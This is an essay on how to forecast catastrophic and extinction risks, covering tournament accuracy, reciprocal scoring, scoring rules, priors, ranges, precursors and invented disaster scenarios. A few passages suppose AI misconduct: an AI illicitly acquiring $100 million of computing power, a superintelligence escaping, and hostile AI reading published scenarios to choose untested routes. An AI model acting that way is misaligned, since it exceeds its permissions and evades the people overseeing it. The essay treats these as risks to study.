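By the middle of 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute published a first check of accuracy that September, summarised in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that chance could easily produce. Educated members of the public did far worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

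Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probabilities they gave to the results AI later achieved on three benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
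| QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

All four results reflect the same rapid improvement in language models, so they are not independent. If they were, multiplying the ratios between the columns would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. If they amount to a single piece of evidence, the ratio is nearer 3 to 1.

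Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, and the experts did so by more. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. The superforecasters expected less change than the experts in both AI and climate technology, which made them less accurate on AI and more accurate on climate. The overall tie may therefore depend on how many questions of each kind happened to resolve first.

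The experts' more accurate forecasts about AI don't directly show that their extinction forecasts are better, because someone can expect fast progress without expecting disaster. In a separate survey, superforecasters put the chance of extinction by AI at 0.225%, or 1% assuming that AI as capable as people, or able to transform the economy, arrives by 2070. So expecting faster progress would bring them considerably closer to the experts, but most of them would still disagree with the median expert about what such systems would do.

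Individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one predicting that a quantity will stay where it is and the other extending its recent trend. The median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. The institute says the simple rules were hard to beat because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen.

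### What a missing correlation shows

The institute had hoped to learn whether accurate forecasters hold different views of the long-term risks. The correlations between short-run accuracy and beliefs about the various risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

With 169 people, chance alone often produces correlations of up to about 0.15 in either direction, so the data can rule out a strong relationship between these scores and beliefs about risk. They are less informative about the relationship between skill and those beliefs, because a score on 38 questions is a noisy measure of skill. Noise shrinks a correlation according to

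observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

where reliability is the correlation one would find between scores on two similar sets of questions. If it were 0.25, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.15 and could pass for nothing. The real reliability may well be low, since questions about unlikely events that nobody expected, and that did not happen, give almost everyone the same score.

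A clear correlation between accuracy and extinction estimates would also have been hard to interpret. Suppose the most accurate participants had given much lower chances of extinction. A general habit of expecting little change would explain this, because it gives accurate forecasts on most questions over three years and also leads to a low estimate of extinction. That habit would not be evidence that the low estimate was right. Defenders of the low estimate therefore could not have used the scores to rebut a critic who called the most accurate participants complacent.

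The null result removes one argument for trusting the superforecasters' lower figures more, namely that the best forecasters share them. It does not make the experts' figures more credible. Forecasting skill may still help with distant risks, but nobody has yet detected its effect there.

The questions were part of the trouble. The institute found that the participants most and least concerned about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-run indicators but disagreed about extinction. As with the early steps towards an intelligence explosion, an outcome that both camps expect cannot help us choose between them. One question looks more useful, which is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A yes would favour the experts by nine to one, but a no would favour the superforecasters by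 only 1.09 to one (99/91).

In a follow-up project, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 22 people who disagreed about AI to find questions, with answers due by 2030, that would most change their beliefs. The concerned group, all experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. To move a sceptic to 20%, the answers would have to be about 200 times as likely if the catastrophe were coming as if it were not. A single question rarely provides such strong evidence, and one that did would probably describe an event close to the catastrophe itself.

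### Paying people to predict each other

In 2022 the institute used reciprocal scoring to score extinction forecasts because it could not score them against the outcome. Karger, Monrad and colleagues developed this method in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021) for questions that have no answer yet or never will. The organiser divides people with good forecasting records into two teams that cannot communicate, and pays each person according to how close their forecast comes to the other team's median.

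A prize for agreement can encourage careful work as well as conformity. In one of their examples, Anna, Bob and Charlie must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and each wins a prize only if all three give the same number. They could all say zero without any thought, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Each of these outcomes is stable, because nobody gains by changing their answer alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that one of the three always does the modelling, and that anyone who does it will reach the same figure, they have to do it too.

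A more general version gives each forecaster a signal, a piece of information about the true value θ. The signals are random but centred on θ, and more effort makes them more precise. A forecaster who submits f then has a payoff of

U = −α(f − θ)² − π(f − f̄)² − C(e)

where f̄ is the average of everyone's forecasts, α is how much she cares about the truth, π is the size of the prize, and C(e) is the cost of effort e. Her own signal is her best estimate of the truth. It is also her best estimate of what others will say, since their signals are centred on the same value. She therefore does best by reporting it honestly, and a larger prize gives her a reason to work harder.

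The argument holds only if the signals are centred on the truth. If everyone has read the same misleading sources, so that the signals are all centred on θ + b instead, forecasters will still report their signals and the average will be wrong by b. The distances between the forecasts will be unchanged, and so will the prizes. A reciprocal score therefore cannot reveal an error that all the participants share, however large the teams are.

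The best evidence for the method comes from a June 2021 experiment in which Karger, Monrad and colleagues asked 1,284 people ten questions about the end of that month, on topics such as Covid cases, the weather and oil prices. One group could win prizes for accuracy, another for matching a panel of superforecasters, and a third only by lottery. On the main measure, those predicting the panel did as well as those predicting the outcomes, with median errors of −0.52 and −0.53 on a scale where lower is better, and both did better than the lottery group's −0.34. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, those predicting the panel did slightly worse than those predicting the outcomes. The method seems to work for questions on which people can look up recent data, such as last week's oil price.

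A second study was closer to the method's intended use. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen excellent forecasters estimated how many American lives 13 Covid policies would save. The teams never communicated, yet their rankings of the policies for 2020 had a correlation of 0.83. Despite this agreement, their forecasts of total deaths were much too low. They expected 280,000 in 2020, and the country reported just under 379,000. Their median forecast for 2021 under existing policies was about 110,000, but the number had reached just under 317,000 by the end of September. When Karger and colleagues surveyed the forecasters anonymously, seven of the 19 who replied in full admitted that they had sometimes reported something other than their exact beliefs, though the difference was usually small.

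In the tournament, the participants who best predicted other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of every extinction risk. Superforecasters in the top fifth on this measure put extinction by AI at 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for superforecasters as a whole. Someone who trusts reciprocal scoring will count this in favour of the lower figures. But part of the gap could arise without any insight into the risk. People tend to assume that others think as they do, and when most estimates are low, that assumption makes a sceptic's predictions more accurate than an alarmed expert's. This can't explain the whole gap, because the top fifth's own estimates were also well below the median they were trying to predict. Even so, their accuracy showed only that they understood the other participants.

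Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, call such scores a "silver standard", to use alongside the gold standard of real outcomes. They would trust the scores only where they demonstrably reduce noise or bias, or predict verifiable outcomes. Nobody has been able to test that last condition for a risk like extinction by AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor go further in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, doubting that more effort brings a forecaster closer to the truth about extinction when there is so little evidence to find. If they are right, forecasters can best match other people's answers by guessing which number those people will think of. Participants in a later round could start from a number the tournament has already published, such as 3% or 0.38%, adjust it slightly for recent news and score well. Their estimates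 would then converge, which an outsider might mistake for progress.

### The forecaster who never goes below 1%

Even scoring forecasts against real outcomes may not reveal that a forecaster exaggerates small risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, with those probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. Both report the true probability, except that one of them says 1% whenever it is below 1%. They find that it would take about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score, and a trillion under the Brier score, for the exact forecaster to have a 95% chance of the better average score.

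The numbers are so large because the cautious forecaster errs on only one question in a hundred, and not by much. If his floor is ε, the exact forecaster's average advantage per question works out at ε²/4 under the logarithmic score and ε³/3 under the Brier score. For a floor of 1%, these are 0.000025 and 0.00000033. Luck moves the score on a single question by something like 0.5 or 0.2. The number of forecasts needed is roughly

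N = 2.7 × (variance of the difference in scores) / (average difference)²

Narayanan and Kapoor estimated only the order of magnitude and left out constants such as the 4 and the 3. Including the constants gives answers of about two billion and two trillion.

These figures depend heavily on the assumption that the two people forecast different events. In that case, nearly all the luck in the comparison comes from questions on which they would have agreed. If they answer the same questions, their scores are identical 99 times in 100, and that luck cancels out. Limiting the contest to rare events also removes the questions on which they agree.

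| Set-up | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions | 2 billion | 2 trillion |
| The same questions | 110,000 | 80,000 |
| The same questions, all with true probabilities below 1% | 1,100 | 800 |

The last row is approximate, because about five of the thousand events would happen and the result would depend on which ones did. But a determined institute could collect a thousand forecasts, so Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that nobody could detect the fault by observation is too strong.

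For the exaggeration they most care about, the test is quicker still. If someone gives 1% to events whose real probability is one in a million, then 300 independent questions will usually be enough, since the chance that 300 events with a 1% probability would all fail to happen is

0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.05

If a forecaster gave the same events a one in 10,000 chance, showing that this was too high would take about 30,000 questions on which no event occurred. The test also cannot detect estimates that are too low.

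In practice, there are too few suitable questions. The tournament has 38 resolved questions so far, and many of them were not about rare events. Someone would have to find hundreds of questions about independent, very unlikely events, all to be settled within a few years. Power station failures and surprise coups might provide enough questions, but Narayanan and Kapoor's doubt about election forecasters would apply here too.

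Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring rules push estimates up. The logarithmic penalty has no upper limit when an unlikely event happens, so an unsure forecaster has reason to choose a number from the upper part of her range. Suppose she thinks the chance of extinction is equally likely to be one in a million, one in 10,000 or one in ten. Her median is 0.01%, but she can expect the best logarithmic score by reporting the average, which is 3.3%. Two people with the same beliefs could therefore publish figures more than 300 times apart. The average is still the right number for a government weighing the cost of a policy against the losses it might prevent, but the forecaster should also say that almost all of it comes from the one-in-ten case.

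Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock suggest getting around the shortage of rare events by letting forecasters practise on simulated worlds. An organiser can run a simulation thousands of times, count the disasters and quickly find out who can tell a one-in-a-thousand chance from a one-in-a-hundred chance. But whoever builds the simulation must first decide how disasters happen in it, and the forecasters disagree about how AI could cause extinction.

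## What a forecaster can do without data on the key step

A forecaster can't learn how probable the key step is from a good record on other questions, or from a simulation built around a guess about that step. People still have to plan for wars, eruptions and new technologies, so forecasters have developed several ways to work without the missing data. They can start by finding out how much of the forecast depends on that data.

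### Isolating the key step

A forecast that runs through several steps is a product of conditional probabilities,

P = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

where each factor is the probability of a step if all the earlier steps have happened. Take the claim that a nuclear war between India and Pakistan would severely cool the whole world. Suppose a forecaster thinks such a war has a 50% chance of including heavy attacks on cities, and that those attacks would have a 60% chance of starting firestorms. Nobody knows the probability q that the soot would then stay aloft for years, so the total is 0.5 × 0.6 × q.

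| Probability that the soot stays aloft (q) | Probability of severe cooling |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 3% |
| 50% | 15% |
| 100% | 30% |

On these figures, the total cannot exceed 30%, whatever the truth about soot. Anyone who claims 60% must dispute the figures for the attacks or the firestorms, and there is at least some evidence about those.

Splitting a forecast can also bring in data that a simple count ignores. Before 1995, the Soufrière Hills volcano on the Caribbean island of Montserrat had not erupted since 1630, and one eruption in 365 years suggests an annual probability of about 0.3%. But the volcano had been restless in the 1890s, 1930s and 1960s. Woo (2017), in *Counterfactual Disaster Risk Analysis*, treats these episodes as possible failed eruptions and writes

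annual chance of eruption = episodes of unrest per year × chance that an episode leads to an eruption

Three episodes in a century make the first factor 3% a year. Woo puts the annual chance of an eruption at about 1%, more than three times the figure from the simple count. This implies a second factor of about one in three, the chance that an episode ends in an eruption. An eruption began in 1995 and destroyed the island's capital within two years. However, Woo was writing two decades later, and the second factor is a judgement. If only one episode in twenty led to an eruption, the annual chance would be 0.15%, and the same method would have reassured the islanders.

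Multiplying the probabilities of the steps covers only one route to the event. If there are five other independent routes, each with a 2% chance, the chance that at least one of them leads to the event is nearly 10%, and a forecaster who has not thought of them will miss all of that probability. Ord and colleagues' formula for the failure of an argument allows for such omissions, but the forecaster must also guess how large that allowance should be.

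Multiplying the steps' probabilities can also give the wrong answer when the steps depend on each other. Suppose a forecaster asks five experts about one step each, all five answer 50%, and the forecaster multiplies the answers to get about 3%. If the earlier steps raise the chance of each later one to 80%, the right answer is 0.5 × 0.8⁴, or about 20%. If the early steps instead alarm people into preventing the later ones, the simple product is too high.

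### Estimating from a count of zero

In the 81 years since the bombing of Nagasaki, nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war. A frequency of zero in 81 would make nuclear war impossible, which few people believe. Laplace's rule of succession avoids this by assuming that, before the first trial, every probability between 0 and 1 was equally credible. After n trials without the event, the chance that it happens in the next one is

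1/(n + 2)

which for 81 years is 1/83, or about 1.2% a year.

The rule of three gives an upper bound instead. It looks for the highest annual probability at which so long a quiet spell would still have had a 5% chance. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives approximately

p = 3/n

or 3.7% a year. Any higher figure is hard to reconcile with the record, although the rule gives no reason to prefer 3% to 0.003%.

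Both results depend on what counts as a trial. Dividing the same 81 years into months or days barely changes the annual figure from Laplace's rule, but counting something other than time can change it a lot. *Catastrophes in high risk years become less likely* (Grilo, 2024) separates the chance that a year is dangerous from the chance that a dangerous year ends in catastrophe, and applies a rule of succession to each. The results below assume that N of the 81 years were dangerous.

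| Dangerous years so far (N) | Chance that next year is dangerous | Chance that a dangerous year ends in war | Chance of war next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2% | 50% | 0.6% |
| 5 | 7% | 14% | 1.0% |
| 20 | 25% | 5% | 1.1% |
| 81 | 99% | 1.2% | 1.2% |

The last column hardly changes after the first few dangerous years. The column before it, which matters far more to a president already in a crisis, falls from 14% to 5% as the number of dangerous years rises from five to twenty. Grilo argues that a long list of near misses should make the next one look less dangerous, although many people would expect the opposite. This is because twenty near misses in a row are about 375,000 times as likely if each had a 5% chance of ending in catastrophe as if each had a 50% chance.

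This assumes that the crises are exchangeable, which a critic could reasonably doubt. Leaders in 1962 had no hotline, and leaders in 2026 have different weapons and more nuclear-armed neighbours.

The estimate also depends on the starting assumption. Another common choice, the Jeffreys prior, gives more weight to probabilities near 0 and 1. It yields 0.5/(n + 1), or 0.6% a year, from the same 81 years.

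A count of zero is almost no evidence about the risk if exposure to the danger has not begun. Human beings have existed for perhaps 300,000 years, which under Laplace's rule gives an annual extinction risk of about one in 300,000. That estimate does not cover the danger from superintelligence, because nobody had built one in those years. For that danger n is zero, so Laplace's rule gives 1/2, which is the average of the prior, and the rule of three divides by zero. Tegmark and Bostrom raised a further difficulty with extinction, which is that survivors will always count zero.

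A different estimate is available when the missing event belongs to a large family. I. J. Good, who later described the intelligence explosion, worked with Alan Turing on the German Enigma code during the Second World War, and they found a formula for the chance that the next observation will be of a kind nobody has seen before:

chance of a new kind ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once ÷ number of observations

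If a file of 400 industrial accidents contains 12 kinds that have occurred only once, the chance that the next accident will be of a new kind is about 12 divided by 400, or 3%. This formula uses the kinds seen once to estimate the chance of an unseen kind because both are rare. According to the National Academies' *Anticipating Rare Events of Major Significance* (2022), the engineer Alon Orlitsky and his students tried it on more than 50,000 terrorist incidents in some 12,000 cities. They used one year's incidents to predict the next year's in places that had seen few or none, and their predictions were close to the actual numbers.

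The formula gives the chance of some new kind of accident, but not which kind or how bad it would be. The result also depends on how finely the observer sorts the accidents on file. If each of the 400 counts as its own kind, every kind has occurred once, and the formula makes the next accident certain to be new. David Aldous, who helped to plan the workshop, objected that such methods ignore structure in the data, such as how cities resemble each other. Orlitsky excluded nuclear war because it either happens or does not, which leaves no large family of events to learn from. He thought prediction was impossible in such a case.

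### Spreading a probability widely

Laplace's rule begins by giving an even chance that the annual probability is above 50%, a strange thing to believe about most catastrophes. A forecaster who doesn't know even the order of magnitude can spread the prior evenly over the logarithm of the probability, so that the range from one in a million to one in 100,000 gets as much weight as the range from one in 100 to one in ten. For a range from a to b,

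median = √(ab)

mean = (b − a) / ln(b/a)

If a forecaster spreads their belief about a probability evenly on a logarithmic scale between one in a million and one in ten, the median is about 0.03% and the mean is about 0.9%. The mean is nearly 30 times the median, although both summarize the same beliefs.

An insurer setting a premium or a government weighing the cost of a precaution needs the mean, because expected losses are proportional to it. The median, 0.03%, indicates where a better-informed estimate would probably fall, and the forecaster should think that estimate equally likely to land above or below it. A regulator who licenses only activities with a risk below one in 1,000 needs instead the chance that the risk is above that limit. That chance is 40%, since two of the five powers of ten in the range lie above one in 1,000.

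The weakness is that the forecaster has to choose where the range ends.

| Range | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million to one in ten | 1 in 3,200 | 0.9% |
| One in a million to certainty | 1 in 1,000 | 7% |
| One in a trillion to one in ten | 1 in 3.2 million | 0.4% |

Raising the top of the range from one in ten to certainty makes the mean eight times larger. Lowering the bottom by a factor of a million only halves the mean, but it divides the median by a thousand. If the decision will depend on the mean, most arguments about such a prior should therefore be about the top of the range. A forecaster who reports only the median is giving a number that depends heavily on the bottom of the range, about which nobody knows anything.

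Evidence can also shift a wide prior a long way without settling the question. If the first range in the table describes the annual chance of nuclear war, 81 years without one lower the mean from 0.9% to about 0.14%. Laplace's rule gives 1.2% from the same record. The estimates differ eightfold only because they start from different priors.

### Giving a range instead of a number

The economist Charles Manski has long argued that researchers should first report what their data imply without any assumption about the part they can't see. Suppose 80% of the people in a survey reply, and 30% of those say yes. The others might all have said no or all have said yes, so between 24% and 44% of the whole group would say yes. Manski calls such a quantity partially identified, because the data limit it to a range but don't determine its exact value. More respondents of the same kind would not narrow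 the range, which would take answers from the missing people or an assumption about them.

The forecast of nuclear cooling has the same form. If nothing is known about the soot, the probability of cooling lies between 0 and 30%. A forecaster might accept that q is at least 10%, because forest fires have sometimes put smoke into the stratosphere, and the range becomes 3 to 30%. Also accepting that q is at most 50% narrows it to 3 to 15%. Each narrowing rests on a stated assumption, so a critic who rejects the last one can return to 3 to 30% without discarding the rest. Manski warns that stronger assumptions make conclusions sharper but less credible.

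*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* applies this idea to extinction by AI, whose probability it treats as only partially identified. It also notes that Nick Bostrom, in a paper on when to build superintelligence, used the probability of doom as an input without claiming to know it, and looked for the best timing at values from 1% to 99%. A reader can then see whether the advice changes across the probabilities they find credible.

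Other writers would drop probabilities where the evidence can't support them. The philosophers Gregor Betz and Joel Katzav have argued that climate models are often better evidence of what could happen than of how likely it is. On Betz's approach, a forecaster sorts proposed futures into those shown to be consistent with what is known, those shown to be inconsistent with it, and those not yet shown to be either. The runaway collapse of Antarctic ice cliffs belongs in the third group, and the IPCC treated it much this way in a separate storyline. This approach lets a forecaster report a possibility without inventing a probability for it. But almost anything can stay in the third group for decades, and an unweighted list gives a mayor with a limited budget no basis for deciding what to prepare for first.

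Robert Lempert and his colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, start from the decision instead. In robust decision making, analysts test each plan against many possible futures, find the conditions under which it fails, and look for a plan that does tolerably well in most of them. A city choosing a sea wall might face costs like these, in billions of dollars, including flood damage.

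| Plan | Sea rises 0.5 m | Sea rises 1 m | Sea rises 2 m | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low wall | 1 | 6 | 20 | 15 |
| High wall | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Low wall on wide foundations, raised later if needed | 2 | 4 | 6 | 1 |

A plan's regret in a given future is how much more it costs than the best plan for that future. The third plan is the cheapest in only one column, but it never costs over a billion dollars more than the best plan. The plain low wall has a lower expected cost than the third plan only if the chance of a two-metre rise is less than about 7% (1 in 15), even if nobody expects a rise of one metre. The council can vote without agreeing on a probability if it can agree on whether the chance of a two-metre rise is above or below 7%.

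The comparison depends heavily on which columns the analysts include. Without the last one, the low wall would look far less reckless. Adding a column for a ten-metre rise might dominate every comparison, even if such a rise were far-fetched. An adaptable plan, such as building a wall that the city can raise later, also isn't always available. With a superintelligence, it would be too late to add the precautions after it had escaped.

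Critics often say that ranges hide judgement. Someone has to choose the limits, and an official who receives "between 1 and 50%" must then pick a figure within them to compare costs and benefits, probably in private. The Nankai committee, by contrast, said openly that it preferred the higher of its two figures and explained why. A range also protects its author, because almost no outcome could discredit a forecast of 1 to 99%. People who prefer ranges reply that a single figure such as 15% looks like a measurement, and that readers will remember it long after they have forgotten the assumptions behind it.

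The second complaint has better evidence. At Parkfield, the governor of California received a narrow interval from one model as the forecast, while the more doubtful figure appeared only in a note. A forecaster can avoid this and still discuss the middle of the range. They can publish the range, the assumption behind each narrowing of it, and the single figure they would use if they had to decide today, labelled as their own judgement so that others can criticise it.

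### Agreeing in advance what would count

The methods above use existing evidence, but rival forecasters can also prepare to use future evidence by agreeing on a precursor before anyone knows whether it will appear. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* gives two examples: an AI system that illicitly acquires $100 million of computing power on its own, and sustained transmission of a new virus between people. The paper adds that, besides agreeing that the precursor must come before the catastrophe, the rivals must agree whether observing it would raise or lower each one's probability of catastrophe. Such proposals often lack this second condition. Without it, one forecaster may raise their probability because they see the precursor as a sign of danger, while the other lowers theirs because they expect it to prompt regulation.

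The laws of probability make these promises easier to check. Let p be a person's present probability of the catastrophe, q their probability that the precursor appears, and p₁ and p₀ the probabilities they would hold afterwards if it did or did not. Then

p = q × p₁ + (1 − q) × p₀

Someone who says that the precursor would make them more worried must also say that its absence would make them less worried, if only slightly. Nobody can honestly plan to count both outcomes in their own favour. Two people might write down the following before the test:

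| | Worried forecaster | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe now | 20% | 0.1% |
| Chance that the precursor appears | 20% | 2% |
| Chance of catastrophe if it appears | 40% | 1% |
| Chance of catastrophe if it does not | 15% | 0.08% |

If the precursor appears, the sceptic's estimate should rise tenfold and the worried forecaster's should double, though the two would still be far apart. For a bystander, its appearance would favour the worried forecaster by ten to one, because that forecaster thought it ten times as likely as the sceptic did. Its absence would favour the sceptic by only 1.2 to one.

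The precursor also has to be one that the catastrophe can't happen without. Its absence is reassuring only to the extent that this is true. Woo warns against relying on a sequence of warning signs just because it has held so far. A landslide, an earthquake or heavy rain can set off a volcano, which may then erupt before the usual signs have given people time to leave. At Mount St Helens in 1980, earthquakes had been intensifying for weeks, but a landslide suddenly took the weight off the magma and released the blast.

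Forecasters need a way to choose among the many possible precursors. The size of the change in belief is a poor guide, because the most shocking events are often very unlikely. The value of information also takes account of how likely each answer is. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, define it as the expected fall in uncertainty,

VOI = H(p) − q × H(p₁) − (1 − q) × H(p₀)

where H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x) measures uncertainty in bits. It is highest at 50% and zero when the answer is known. Consider a person who gives a catastrophe a 10% chance. A question with a 20% chance of a yes, which would raise that to 30%, while a no would lower it to 5%, is worth 0.064 bits. An event that would raise it to 90%, but has only a one-in-1,000 chance of happening, is worth 0.0025 bits, about 25 times less.

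In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) used a measure of this kind to look for good questions about extinction by AI. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, and asked each to name events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would greatly change their estimate of the risk. Some events were conditional on earlier ones, so the results formed trees. The team turned the events into 75 questions with precise rules for settling them. One was whether, by 2030, AI systems will do any of several things to the people of a country, such as stopping at least 5% of adults from voting in a national election. Eight superforecasters then estimated how each answer would change their own estimate of the risk.

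Among questions due to be resolved by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular questions about AI on two forecasting websites. The best interview question, about large-scale deaths caused by AI and an ineffectual response, scored 6.3% of the value of learning whether extinction will happen, which is the maximum. The best popular question scored 0.28%. The interviews therefore produced much better questions, but even the best one, which concerns a disaster everyone would hope to avoid, would leave the superforecasters with most of their uncertainty.

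Eight people is also a very small sample, and each was predicting their own change of mind. McCaslin and colleagues plan to check those predictions when the questions begin to resolve in 2030, which is the earliest anyone can. Experts seemed to give more weight to questions about whether developers had managed to align advanced systems, and superforecasters to questions about concrete harm. Because nearly every expert was worried and nearly every superforecaster was sceptical, the study can't separate the effect of expertise from that of prior opinion.

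*All forecasting is conditional forecasting* argues that people who disagree often see the world differently, so a shared list of questions may leave out things that one of them relies on. Letting each person draw their own tree avoids this, but the trees may then have few branches in common to test. In *Conditional Trees* (2024), the forecasting website Metaculus opened the extinction question and four of the best indicators to the public. The series, which closes in 2100, should at least show whether the indicators matter to people outside the original group.

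The interviews took a lot of work, and McCaslin and colleagues suggested that language models might do some of it. Dai and colleagues tested eight models on 293 questions from the betting site Polymarket. Each model proposed an intermediate question and was scored on how far the market price moved around the time the answer became known. Three of the strongest models only narrowly beat a baseline that used random timing, and the weaker ones did not clearly beat it. Scores correlated strongly with general ability (0.90), so later models may do better. But markets provide this kind of feedback only on questions that will soon have an answer. A model that learns to find questions that move the price of a bet on a recession may be no better at finding questions that would change minds about extinction.

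### Looking for routes nobody has imagined

An agreed precursor tests only the routes that someone has thought of. Woo proposes looking for other routes in disasters that nearly happened. The analyst takes a past event, asks what small change would have made it much worse, and estimates how likely that change was. In 1994, for example, hijackers intended to fly an airliner into the Eiffel Tower, but an informant revealed the plan and French commandos stormed the plane. Woo puts the chance that the informant would have failed at 10% or more. By that estimate, the record lacked a precedent for the attacks of September 2001 only by luck. If the 1994 plot had succeeded, airlines might have changed their rules for hijackings six years earlier.

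Insurers' records leave out near misses because they caused no loss. In 2004, forecasters at one stage gave Hurricane Ivan a 25% chance of striking New Orleans as an extreme storm. It turned away, and Hurricane Katrina hit the city the following year. An analyst can also take an event that did happen and imagine a different cause. A gas pipeline exploded in San Bruno, California, in 2010 after maintenance work cut the power to its control system, and Woo points out that a hacker could have cut the power deliberately.

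These warnings are much easier to find once the disaster has happened. Countless past events might have led to catastrophe if they had gone slightly differently, and an analyst in 2000 would have had to pick the hijacking out of all of them. The probabilities are also judgements. Because the method works by imagining changes to past events, an analyst using it will find a variation on a known danger sooner than a mechanism that has never begun to operate.

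In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose using invented disasters to estimate risks that have no historical record. They divide catastrophes into those people have observed, those people have only imagined, and those that are, in the paper's phrase, known to God alone. In their method, one team writes a detailed story of a disaster, and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimates how often such a disaster would happen and what it would cost. An agency adds the result to its estimate of the total risk, publishes it and commissions the next story. They base the method on an exercise in which American insurers estimate their losses from invented attacks, such as a car bomb that scatters radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta.

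The best part of the proposal is that different people write the story and estimate its probability. A vivid story makes a disaster feel more likely, and its writer will find that effect hard to resist. Underwriters who had no part in writing it can more easily decide that the probability is close to zero. A detailed story also shows where someone could intervene, for example when a terrorist looks for a laboratory.

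Carpenter and colleagues use a simple formula for what the exercise adds. If an imagined disaster happens λ times a year on average and costs ξ each time, the expected annual loss is λξ. An analyst who doesn't speculate, and notices only a fraction π of such risks, will underestimate the loss by

(1 − π) × λ × ξ

With one disaster per 1,000 years, a cost of $500 billion and π at 40%, the shortfall is $300 million a year. But λ and ξ come from the underwriters, so the formula measures the shortfall against their estimate, not against the true risk. Carpenter and colleagues allow for random errors that average out to zero, but if the underwriters all share a mistake, adding more stories will repeat it. The total may also count ten stories about the same sort of attack as ten separate risks.

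Carpenter and colleagues admit that writers will favour whatever resembles disasters they already know, and that some routes will not occur to any team. A team that has written many stories may even become too confident that few routes remain. They also raise a problem specific to hostile AI systems, which might read the published stories and choose a different route. They therefore suggest keeping some of the speculation secret, although this would also hide it from people who could find its mistakes.
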